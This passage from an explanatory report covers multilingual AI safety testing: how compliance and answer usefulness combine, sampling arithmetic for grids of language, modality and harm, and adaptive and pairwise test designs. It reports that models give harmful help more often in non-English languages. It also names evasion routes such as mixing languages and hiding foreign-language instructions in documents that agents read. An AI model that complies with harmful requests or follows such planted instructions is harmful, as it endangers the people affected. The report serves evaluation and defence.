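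The Zephyr result is weak evidence either way about whether hazardous knowledge survives in other languages, because such a small, old model may have had little biology knowledge in Telugu to begin with. A convincing test would put the same hazardous questions to a current model in many languages, before and after removal, and would also let it answer in English.

### Compliance times usefulness

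To estimate how much harm a model could do in a language, a tester has to combine willingness with capability:

expected harmful help = chance of compliance × average usefulness of the answers it gives when it complies

Usefulness runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (everything the person needed). The table compares English with two versions of language L, using invented numbers.

| | Chance of compliance | Usefulness | Expected harmful help |
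|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| L, garbled answers | 30% | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| L, clumsy answers translated into English | 30% | 0.60 | 0.180 |

In the first version of L, the model complies 15 times as often as in English, but its answers are one-fifteenth as useful, so its weaker fluency offsets its weaker refusals. Steps are missing or make no sense, and translation can't restore them. The small models that stopped refusing in Somali may be close to this case, because most of their answers were too unclear to count as harmful.

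In the second version, the model makes grammatical mistakes and chooses odd words, but the content is mostly right. A speaker of L might find the answer almost unreadable, but translation software can still turn it into usable English. The expected harm is therefore ten times as high as for an English request. Yong and colleagues translated GPT-4's 2023 answers back into English before judging them harmful, so those answers were still harmful after translation. Sometimes no translation is needed. In the joint exercise by government institutes, one model answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English.

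A judge who grades the fluency of the original answer could confuse the two cases. Grading both the original and its translation would help tell them apart, as long as the translator doesn't fill in missing content.

The formula describes a single request, and the comparison changes when someone keeps asking. If they ask 50 times, each attempt is independent, and extra harmful answers add nothing, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, in English and almost 100% in L. Multiplying by usefulness gives 0.57 for English and 0.06 for L with garbled answers. The two were equally risky for one request, but English is nearly ten times as risky when someone asks 50 times.

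Usefulness also depends on the user. A specialist might notice and correct a wrong quantity in a translated procedure, but a novice probably wouldn't. Anthropic's finding about uncorrected errors came from people using the model directly, and translation would add more errors.

Testers also can't multiply a published compliance rate by a published capability score, because the requests a model complies with may get more or less useful answers than average. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests in L, and its helpful-only version gives answers with an average usefulness of 0.6 across all of them. The product is 0.12. But if the model complies mainly with the mildest requests, where answers average 0.2, the correct figure is 0.04. If it complies mainly with technical requests whose danger it fails to recognise, where answers average 0.9, the correct figure is 0.18.

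## How many languages and modalities are enough to test

A test plan is a grid in which each cell is one combination of language, modality and harm category, such as spoken requests about fraud in Hindi. People speak more than 7,000 languages, so no developer can test every cell. How much testing is enough depends on what the developer wants to claim.

### Average users, worst-served groups and attackers

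A developer that wants to know how often its model fails in ordinary use can sample harmful requests in proportion to use, so a language with 30% of the requests would supply 30% of the test. A good result would support a claim such as "fewer than 1% of users' harmful requests get a harmful answer". OpenAI's forecast of rule-breaking from real ChatGPT conversations broadly follows this approach.

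An average weighted by use can hide a complete failure in one language. A language with 0.5% of the requests adds only half a percentage point to the average even if every harmful request in it succeeds. More seriously, if people stop using a product because it works badly in their language, that language loses weight and the average improves, although the model hasn't changed.

Under a fairness standard, the tester instead judges the model by the group it serves worst. The tester measures the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests separately in each language and uses the highest. A good result would support the claim that this rate is no more than 1% in any tested language. The test also needs harmless requests, because a model that refused everything in Igbo would otherwise pass.

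The result depends heavily on how the tester defines the groups. Qwen3Guard missed 77% of hateful statements in Hindi written in Latin letters, and a test in the usual Hindi script would not have measured this. A tester can split almost any language further by script, dialect or region, and the standard gives no reason to stop at any particular level.

A security standard has to cover the weakest combination of language, modality and harm, because an attacker can choose it. Meeting the standard would mean that no tested combination lets more than 1% of requests through. But attackers can also use combinations that weren't tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, lists several ways around such a test in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), including mixing languages in one prompt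 and hiding foreign-language instructions in a document that an agent will read. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) No finite test can therefore show that a model has no weak combination.

A 1% rate also gives little protection against someone who keeps trying, since a hundred independent attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, which the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts by an automated attacker. But the test measures the worst case over attempts, not over languages, so a model could pass it in English and fail it in Zulu.

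### The arithmetic of a full grid

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to a share p of the requests in a cell. The chance of seeing no unsafe answers to n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If none of 100 prompts gets an unsafe response, that therefore shows only that the unsafe-response rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is probably below 1% takes about 300 prompts with no unsafe responses. The table applies this to a plan with 50 languages, four modalities and ten harm categories, which has 2,000 cells, one for each combination.

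| Claim | Separate samples | Prompts, if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% on average over users | 1 | 300 |
| Below 1% in each language | 50 | 15,000 |
| Below 1% in each cell | 2,000 | 600,000 |

The 300 prompts for the average would include only one or two from a language with 0.5% of use.

Even 600,000 prompts are too few to clear all 2,000 cells at once, because the 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. If the true rate were exactly 1% in every cell, about 100 cells would still test clean by luck. To keep the chance of clearing even one such cell below 5%, the tester would need about 1,055 clean prompts per cell, or 2.1 million in total.

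A very safe model would also give unsafe answers in some cells. If its true rate of unsafe answers were 0.1% everywhere, about a quarter of the cells would show at least one in 300 answers. A single unsafe answer raises the upper bound on a cell's rate to about 1.6%, so the tester would need more prompts in roughly 500 cells even though the true rate there was only 0.1%.

The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent and that the judge catches every unsafe answer. If 300 prompts are 30 requests with ten rewordings each, and the model responds the same way to all ten, the bound is about 10%. In the joint exercise by government institutes, the judge caught only 52 of the 111 unacceptable answers in Japanese. If a judge with that detection rate flags none of the answers to 300 prompts, the bound is about 2.1%.

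Running 600,000 prompts is feasible, since the Stanford study of MultiJail collected about 1.9 million answers, though from only 3,150 prompts. Writing or translating hundreds of thousands of different prompts and having fluent speakers check them is much harder. For chemical, biological and similar risks, the Frontier Model Forum wants testing in each language to combine native fluency with subject expertise, and few people have both.

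The grid also leaves out prompts that mix languages. Fifty languages form 1,225 pairs, and testing each pair like a separate language would take another 14.7 million prompts. Because a failure could come from either the model or its filters, the Forum also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, which would double the total.

The Forum proposes handling the problem of scale by testing languages at three levels. High-priority languages would get full testing, additional languages a basic version, and low-resource languages at least a minimum safety check. Developers would choose the priority languages by number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse the model, available resources, and variety of language families and scripts. Jailbreak tests would cover more languages than other tests, because attackers can use languages that few customers use. This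 is a sensible compromise between the three standards, though the Forum doesn't suggest how many languages or prompts each level needs.

### What developers and public indexes cover

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is unusually specific about the languages tested. Anthropic tested the model on single harmful and harmless messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The reported rates combine all seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of answers to harmful requests were harmless, compared with 99.53% in the Claude app, whose system prompt includes safety instructions. The model refused almost none of the harmless requests in either setting.

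If each language had the same number of prompts and all the failures were in one language, that language's failure rate would be 37% without the system prompt and 3.3% in the app. Such concentration is unlikely. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences across the same seven languages. But a pooled rate can't confirm that the differences are also minimal for Fable 5.1, and it doesn't match any of the three standards. It isn't the worst language's rate, and it is an average over users only if the prompts happen to follow the pattern of use.

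None of the seven languages is low-resource. Anthropic's general-knowledge tests include Yoruba, so it has published evidence that the model is useful in that language. The seven-language test doesn't show whether the model refuses harmful requests in Yoruba. Anthropic doesn't name a language in its description of the multi-turn safety tests. It also tests how coding agents and agents that operate a computer respond to harmful requests.

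OpenAI organises its tests for GPT-6 Astra more by modality. It reports separate results for difficult real conversations, requests that combine text and images, and tasks where the model takes actions, but it doesn't name the languages for any of these. OpenAI chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the results can't support a claim about average users. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists separate system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1.

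Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, has separate entries for text, multilingual and image-to-text safety. Each gives only the change from Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the largest change is a third of a percentage point. The entries don't show how often the model gives unsafe answers, or which languages Google included under "multiple languages". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists newer cards, including one for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026 and a separate one for its Gemini 3.8 audio models.

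AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is probably the best-known public multilingual index. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it covers 12 areas of harm in English, French and Chinese and includes requests that combine text and images. MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese.

| | Languages in the main safety tests | Forms tested | How results are reported |
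|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Seven, named | Text, coding and computer use | One rate for all seven languages |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Not named | Text, text with images, actions | Separately by form |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | "Multiple", not named | Text, images | Change from the previous model |
| AILuminate | Three, named | Text, text with images | Public benchmark |

The number of languages can also be misleading when the test measures something other than safety. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes testing the guard model in 14 languages, but with general knowledge questions, which OpenAI notes don't directly assess how well the model classifies content. The same model did much worse on UbuntuGuard in African languages than in English.

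The international commitments on this subject are broad. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognise a need for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. The Frontier Model Forum welcomes the commitments but mentions no minimum number of languages, modalities or prompts. Anthropic says its compliance framework addresses California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but it doesn't cite either as a reason for its choice of seven languages.

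Academic research can't currently fill these gaps. In a 2025 survey, Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 safety publications from the main language technology conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. They found about ten times as much work on English as on Chinese, and the gap between English and other languages was growing. Chinese has an enormous amount of text and many researchers, so a shortage of data can't explain its small share.

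The survey predates the many multilingual studies of 2025 and 2026 and leaves out work published elsewhere, so the balance may have improved. But counting papers by language can overstate coverage. Lemofouet and colleagues criticise earlier reviews, including this one, for treating African languages as part of a generic low-resource group. A result in Swahili could appear to cover Twi and Amharic, which belong to other language families or branches and where results may be quite different.

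### Harms that a test's authors never listed

Even a full grid of languages and modalities covers only the harm categories that someone thought to include. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that the missing categories are the more serious gap. Most benchmark authors write in English and draw on American or British law and Western institutions, so the harms they miss are likely to be concentrated outside those settings. Running more prompts from the same categories would not reveal them.

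Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to measure oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. In a study published in 2020, the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The calibration was sound for the people it included, and measuring the same people more times would not have exposed the problem.

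Gaikwad checked whether English tests still miss failures in a current open model by running 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, on Llama-3.1-8B in six languages. Software translated the requests, and a small guard model labelled the answers. The test took about two hours on a laptop. The table shows the number of unsafe answers.

| | Standard requests (50) | Requests with a context passage (25) | Total (75) |
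|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The guard model labelled 35 of the 375 non-English answers unsafe (9.3%) and none of the 75 English ones. The 375 answers aren't fully independent, because they come from the same 75 requests. But the difference remains fairly clear when languages are compared with English one at a time. If the true rates were equal, a gap as large as Swahili's would arise about 0.3% of the time, and one as large as Tagalog's about 3%. By the 3/n rule, finding no unsafe answers among 75 in English is compatible with a true rate of up to 4%.

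The missing 25 requests concern copyright. Gaikwad excluded them because the model reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so the results measured ability rather than safety. That is a good reason, but the exclusion also removed requests on which the model did badly in English, and it probably wouldn't have kept its clean record if they had been included.

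The machine labels are a bigger weakness. A model that was equally safe in all six languages would have produced the same totals if the guard model had wrongly flagged none of its safe answers in English and about 9% in the other five. Gaikwad acknowledges that no Yoruba speaker checked the six flagged answers to Yoruba requests with context, and that the study has no check on the guard model's errors. Translation is a smaller concern, since keeping only requests on which two translation programs broadly agreed changed each language's rate by at most 2.4 points.

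Gaikwad suggests that the gap is much smaller than GPT-4's 79% jailbreak rate in 2023 because developers have since improved multilingual safety training. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 2023 figure is for a different model and pools attempts in four languages.

More importantly, every request in the experiment came from HarmBench's own list, so it tested whether refusals carry over to other languages, not whether there are harms the list misses. The result offers some evidence that failures are more common outside English, which is one premise of Gaikwad's argument.

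### Whether automation can find a missing category

Several studies have found that automated red teaming uncovers more failures than people do, at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts this for a fixed list of harms but argues that automated testing can't identify harms missing from the list. Recognising a missing harm usually requires familiarity with a place where it occurs. User reports might reveal some of these harms, but Gaikwad points out that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news.

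The claim is true almost by definition for an attacker that only rewords prompts from a list, but it is less certain for current models that can choose their own approach. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them without human direction. A model like that could presumably also read a country's laws, court cases and local news and suggest harms that a benchmark leaves out. Social harms are harder to confirm than software flaws, though, because a working exploit proves that a flaw exists, while someone has to judge whether a phrase is a threat in a particular town.

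The evidence that people do better is also indirect. The Frontier Model Forum describes a challenge in which Singapore had more than 350 people from nine Asian countries test models in regional languages. The participants elicited more than 1,000 stereotypes and identified several cultural blind spots. But the organisers had already chosen stereotypes as the target, so participants supplied local examples of a known category. UbuntuGuard shows that local experts' questions are useful, but it doesn't compare them with questions that a model might have proposed from local sources.

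According to Gaikwad, the claim that automation can't find missing categories would be refuted if an automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators did. The claim could survive that test too easily, because the restriction rules out the most promising kind of automation. A fairer test would give local evaluators and a current model the same benchmark and ask both which harms it lacks, with the model free to search sources in the local language. Other local reviewers, unaware of who had made each suggestion, would then decide which were real and new. Until someone runs such a test, the claim is plausible for older methods but unproven for the strongest models.

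Gaikwad's practical proposals don't depend on the answer. One is to measure how efficiently a method searches a fixed list separately from how quickly it adds harms that nobody had catalogued. Another is for every benchmark to declare which languages, jurisdictions and settings it does and doesn't represent. Anthropic's list of seven languages and 16 policy areas is already a partial declaration. From a fuller one, a hospital in Kenya could learn, for example, that a test contained no Swahili and assumed American medical law. Benchmark authors could list only the exclusions they knew about, so local evaluators would still have to look for others.

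## How to choose a small sample of languages, modalities and prompts

A tester with a few thousand prompts has to leave most combinations of language, harm and modality untested. There are few enough modalities to test them all, but the tester has to choose which languages to sample, how many prompts to give each one, and which combinations to try.

### Choosing languages

Testers often pick languages for convenience, because a test set already exists or a colleague speaks them. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) compares this habit with typological sampling, which picks languages with very different grammars. The paper describes each language by about 200 grammatical features, such as whether it has definite articles, and treats two languages as further apart the more features they differ on.

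They tried two ways of building a sample. Both start with the most unusual language and the one furthest from it, then add one language at a time:

- **MaxSum** adds the language with the largest total distance from those already in the sample.
- **MaxMin** adds the language that is furthest from its nearest neighbour in the sample.

Suppose the sample contains languages A and B, and that language C is 9 units from A and 2 from B, while D is 5 from each. MaxSum adds C because its total distance from A and B is 11, compared with 10 for D, even though C closely resembles B. MaxMin adds D because its nearest neighbour is 5 units away, compared with 2 for C. MaxSum therefore collects extreme cases, which suits a worst-case estimate, and MaxMin spreads the sample more evenly.

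The table compares samples of 20 languages with the average over every available language (1,506 for topic classification and 89 for translation).

| Average score | Convenience | MaxSum | MaxMin | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification, mBERT | 39.7 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Topic classification, XLM-R Large | 59.7 | 5.9 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Translation into English, NLLB-200 | 46.6 | 30.1 | 31.5 | 32.7 |

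The convenience samples greatly overstated performance. Simple random samples were much more accurate, averaging 14.3 for mBERT and 34.7 for translation, although a single random sample could easily be off by a few points. Avoiding convenience samples therefore matters more than which of the other methods is used. The classification results are an extreme case. Guessing among the six topics would score about 17, so these older models had learned almost nothing useful about most of the languages.

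All of these are ordinary language tasks, and grammatical distance may be the wrong measure for safety, since Welo Data found that word order had no meaningful effect. Ploeger and colleagues also note that their grammatical data don't cover culture. But their method works with any measure of distance, so a tester could use script, region or share of web text instead.

Another easy measure is how well the model translates a language. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) found that translation quality predicted performance on other tasks well, with typical correlations of about 0.9 for Microsoft's Phi-4. But those tasks didn't measure safety, and a model can be less safe in a language it knows well.

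The tester also has to decide which languages are eligible. Ploeger and colleagues used MaxSum to find the language that would add the most diversity to each of five existing test sets, and for three of them it selected Tariana, which is spoken in a remote part of the Brazilian Amazon. They don't recommend adding Tariana to every test, and suggest first narrowing the list of candidates by speakers' needs and available data.

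For a safety test, one can reasonably group the eligible languages by resource level and script, then draw at random from each group. The random draw lets the tester calculate how far the sample's average is likely to be from the average over all eligible languages. A MaxSum sample is extreme by design, so its average isn't an estimate of the overall rate.

### More languages or more prompts

Suppose a tester draws k languages at random and sends n different prompts in each. The uncertainty in the average unsafe-response rate has two parts:

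variance ≈ (between-language variance ÷ k) + (within-language variance ÷ kn)

The between-language variance measures how much the true unsafe-response rate differs between languages. The within-language variance is p(1 − p), where p is the unsafe-response rate. The square root of the estimate's total variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average.

In an invented example, the average unsafe-response rate is 20%, the standard deviation between languages is 10 percentage points, and the budget is 3,000 prompts. With ten languages, the variance of the estimated average is 0.10²/10 + 0.16/3,000 = 0.00105, which gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

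| Languages | Prompts in each | Standard error of the average | Standard error for one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 60 | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |

Spreading the same number of prompts over fifty languages instead of ten halves the error in the average across languages. Sending ten times as many prompts in the original ten would hardly reduce that error, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the languages left out. But with fifty languages, each gets fewer prompts and its result is less precise, so the better choice depends on whether the tester wants to know the average or the rate in particular languages.

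If the product supports only those fifty languages and the tester covers them all, the between-language term disappears and the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

These figures assume that every language gets different requests. Testers usually translate one set into every language, so an unusually easy or badly written request affects all the results. If the difficulty of requests has a standard deviation of 20 points, and difficult requests are difficult in every language, the standard error with shared requests becomes 3.4 points for ten languages and 3.0 for fifty. Most of the advantage of fifty languages disappears because the 3,000 prompts are translations of only 60 requests.

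Shared requests are still better for comparing languages, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. A tester who wants both a comparison and an average can use some shared requests and some that appear in only one language. Neuwinger and colleagues' collection of over a million validated prompts in 44 languages makes this easier. Its localised prompts also exposed failures that the translated ones did not.

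The margin of error also has to account for translations that share the same request. Wan and Wang (2026) had a similar problem in *M3-Test*, where several questions were about the same image. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole images, each with all its questions. A multilingual tester can do the same with whole requests, each with all its translations.

To estimate an average unsafe-response rate efficiently, a tester should send more prompts in languages where the results vary more. If the languages count equally, the number of prompts for each should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is that language's unsafe-response rate. This is 0.40 for a language with a 20% rate and 0.14 for one with a 2% rate, so the language with the higher rate should get nearly three times as many prompts. The tester doesn't know these rates in advance. *Active Testing of Large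 Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a cheaper model to predict which groups of questions will have the most varied results, which works only if similar questions are difficult for both models.

### Finding the weak cells

A sample can give an accurate average and still miss a few very weak languages. If 10% of languages are weak, a random sample of ten will miss them all 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a sample of 29 will do so less than 5% of the time. That is a good reason to test about 30 languages when the aim is to find at least one weak one, though they may not include the weakest.

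The tester also has to notice the weakness. The tester can do this efficiently by screening many cells with a few prompts each, then retesting the suspicious ones with more. Suppose weak cells give unsafe answers 20% of the time and the others 2%. If the tester screens each cell with 20 prompts and flags any with at least two unsafe answers, the screen would catch 93% of the weak cells and wrongly flag 6% of the others.

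The worst cell in a screen usually looks worse than it is. Suppose 50 cells all have a true unsafe-response rate of 5%. With 20 prompts in each, the worst would show a rate of about 18% on average, just by chance. The rate to report is therefore the one from the confirmation stage, excluding the screening results.

Confirming failures found in the screen requires new prompts. Rerunning the original ones would show whether the model's randomness caused the failures, but not whether the screen happened to include unusually difficult or badly translated requests. When Wan and Wang reran inputs that had failed, about 90% failed again. This shows that failures on those inputs were mostly repeatable, but not how often new inputs would fail.

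Repeated runs are useful instead for finding individual prompts that a model nearly always answers. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, ran 100 harmful prompts many times on GPT-4o-mini. It refused most of them more than 95% of the time, but they estimated a 90% chance that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. A single run can't distinguish a prompt that the model always answers from one that it answers occasionally.

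### Covering every pair of factors

Ten languages, five harm categories and four modalities make 200 cells. A pairwise design tests fewer cells but includes every pair of levels at least once: every language with every harm, every language with every modality, and every harm with every modality. It needs at least 50 cells, because there are 50 pairs of language and harm. Fifty are also enough if the modalities rotate:

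| | Fraud | Weapons | Hate | Self-harm | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | Text | Image | Speech | Tool call | Text |
| Language 2 | Image | Speech | Tool call | Text | Text |
| Language 3 | Speech | Tool call | Text | Text | Image |
| Language 4 | Tool call | Text | Text | Image | Speech |
| Language 5 | Text | Text | Image | Speech | Tool call |

Languages 6 to 10 repeat the pattern. Text appears twice in each row because there are five harms but only four modalities.

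The design can miss a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of language, harm and modality. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to spoken requests about fraud in Language 1, but refuses when any of the three is different. The plan includes text requests about fraud in Language 1, spoken requests about hate in Language 1, and spoken requests about fraud in Language 3, and the model would refuse all of them. The plan covers only 10 of the 50 spoken cells, so if a single spoken cell has a weakness, and it is equally likely to be any of the 50, the plan has an 80% chance of missing it.

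If a model does badly on spoken fraud prompts in Language 3, the cause could be the language, the modality, the type of harm or a combination. The tester can find out which by changing one factor at a time in follow-up tests.

With more factors, a tester can cover every combination of values for any three or four of them. *STELLAR* (2026) used a four-way design as a baseline for safety tests with too many features to test every combination. With only three factors, covering every three-way combination means testing all 200 cells.

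The best evidence on how well pairwise designs find failures comes from *M3-Test*, which isn't about safety. Wan and Wang asked four small open models ordinary questions about images, then degraded the images and added typing errors to the questions. Two Qwen models passed some questions under every separate change to the image or the text, but failed 26–29% of those questions under at least one of 400 combinations of changes. Testing one factor at a time would have missed these failures.

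They then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations for each question. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions each method found for the Qwen models.

| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Pairwise design | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | about 80% |

The pairwise design beat random choice, but knowing where other models had failed was much more useful. Pairwise designs are therefore best used for an initial screen, when the tester has little idea where the failures are.

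### Using early results to choose later tests

An adaptive test uses early results to decide what the remaining prompts should test. *CART* (2026) starts with a broad test, then uses more of its budget to test the kinds of risk that produce failures.

In Thompson sampling, a common method, the tester keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each cell. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, the average of that range after r failures in n prompts is (r + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The average is 25% for a cell with two failures in ten prompts, 8% for one with none in ten, and 50% for an untested cell. At each step, the tester draws a random value from each cell's range, tests the cell with the highest value and updates its range. Most prompts therefore go to cells that have failed often or that the tester knows little about.

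*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) tried a version of this on 824 recorded trials of an AI agent doing airline customer service, weighting each failure by its impact. With 50 trials, the method found 86% of what a tester who knew the results in advance could have found, compared with 25% when the trials were divided equally among tasks. The advantage shrank as the number of trials grew.

An adaptive test overestimates the overall failure rate because it deliberately targets likely failures. If two languages have unsafe-response rates of 2% and 30%, the average is 16%, but a test that sends 80% of its prompts to the weaker language would find unsafe answers about 24% of the time. The tester has to correct for this by weighting the results, or estimate the average from a separate random sample. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), which corrects for how it selects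 questions, reports estimation errors 32% lower on average than with uniform random testing.

Adaptive testing saves fewer runs when nearly every prompt gets the same result. Kher and colleagues' method saved more than 40% of the runs on three other benchmarks, but almost none when they counted how many of the 100 harmful prompts GPT-4o-mini refused more than 95% of the time. With a threshold of 80% or less, it saved 54–84%. A tester who needs to show that refusals are extremely reliable can therefore expect smaller savings.

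### Predicting cells without testing them

A tester can also use other models' results to predict a new model's results. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted scores on whole benchmarks from 5% of the questions, using results from 30 other models to find the most informative ones (*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*). Their method did worse when it had results from only a few models.

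In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind predicted a new model's result on each question from its answers so far and other models' results. They then chose the next question to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. Competing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many questions as *ProEval* to estimate Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate to within 1 percentage point.

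In a preliminary experiment, learning from a text safety dataset cut the method's error on an image safety dataset from 11.1 to 5.5 points with 15 samples. This suggests results in one modality can help predict those in another. But the models were judging whether content was harmful, so the experiment doesn't show that text refusals predict image refusals.

Prediction can fail badly when the new model differs from the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues found that learning from dissimilar models could make the error up to 100 times as large. Their method therefore groups similar models and makes no estimate if the new model's group has fewer than three members. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. They concluded that such methods fail on new models whose abilities are unknown, which is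 where testers need them most.

The same problem arises in multilingual safety. A tester who chose Swahili and Javanese because GPT models failed in them would have started with the wrong languages for Grok, which was least safe in English. For a model family missing from its data, the Stanford formula in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* did slightly worse than a simple average of other models' results for the same prompt and language (an AUC of 0.834 compared with 0.863). For a language missing from its data, the tests show that the formula ranks answers well, but not that it gets the overall rate right.

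Predictions are useful for deciding which cells to test next, but they don't give good grounds for declaring an untested cell safe. A tester can check the predictions by also testing some cells chosen at random. If the random cells fail as often as the cells predicted to fail, the predictions aren't helping the tester choose what to test.

### A plan for 6,000 prompts

Suppose a chat model supports 100 languages and four modalities, and its developer cares about five kinds of harm. That makes 2,000 combinations of language, modality and harm. The tester's budget covers 6,000 prompts and two fluent reviewers in each of 30 languages.

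The tester first groups the languages by resource level and script, then draws 29 at random across the groups and adds English for comparison. Combining these 30 languages with five harms and four modalities gives 600 combinations.

| Stage | Cells or languages | Prompts in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen with a pairwise design | 150 cells | 20 | 3,000 |
| Check over-refusal on harmless requests | 30 languages | 20 | 600 |
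| Follow up in untested cells | 45 cells | 20 | 900 |
| Confirm the worst cells | 15 cells | 100 | 1,500 |

The screening test has 150 cells that follow the rotation shown above, so every language gets 100 harmful prompts with the same mix of modalities. In each cell, ten prompts are versions of requests shared by all the languages and ten are unique to that cell. Reviewers check the prompts before the test and afterwards read every answer that the judge model marks unsafe, plus a random sample of the rest, so that the tester can correct for the judge's errors in each language.

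Twenty harmless requests per language are enough to notice if a model refuses a large share of ordinary questions, but too few to measure small differences between languages.

In the follow-up round, the tester picks 30 untested cells that resemble those with failures. If the model failed on spoken fraud requests in Tamil, the next tests would include typed fraud requests and spoken privacy requests in Tamil. The tester also draws another 15 cells at random to check whether choosing by resemblance works.

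In the confirmation stage, the tester runs 100 fresh prompts in each of the 15 cells that had the highest unsafe-response rates in the screening and follow-up stages, and publishes the new rates with their margins of error. If a cell produces no unsafe answers, its true rate is probably below 3%. The tester also reruns any prompt that produced an unsafe answer, to see whether it does so every time or only occasionally.

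The screening results for the 29 randomly drawn languages would give their average unsafe-response rate with a standard error of about 2.4 points, under the earlier assumptions about how much languages and requests vary. If a tenth of the supported languages are weak, the sample almost certainly includes at least one. But the developer couldn't claim that every combination is safe, because 405 of the 600 cells in the chosen languages and the other 70 languages would remain untested.

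When testing the next version of the model, the tester can reuse the failed prompts to check whether the developer has fixed those failures. But the tester should write new prompts to estimate the rates, since the developer may have trained the model on the old ones.
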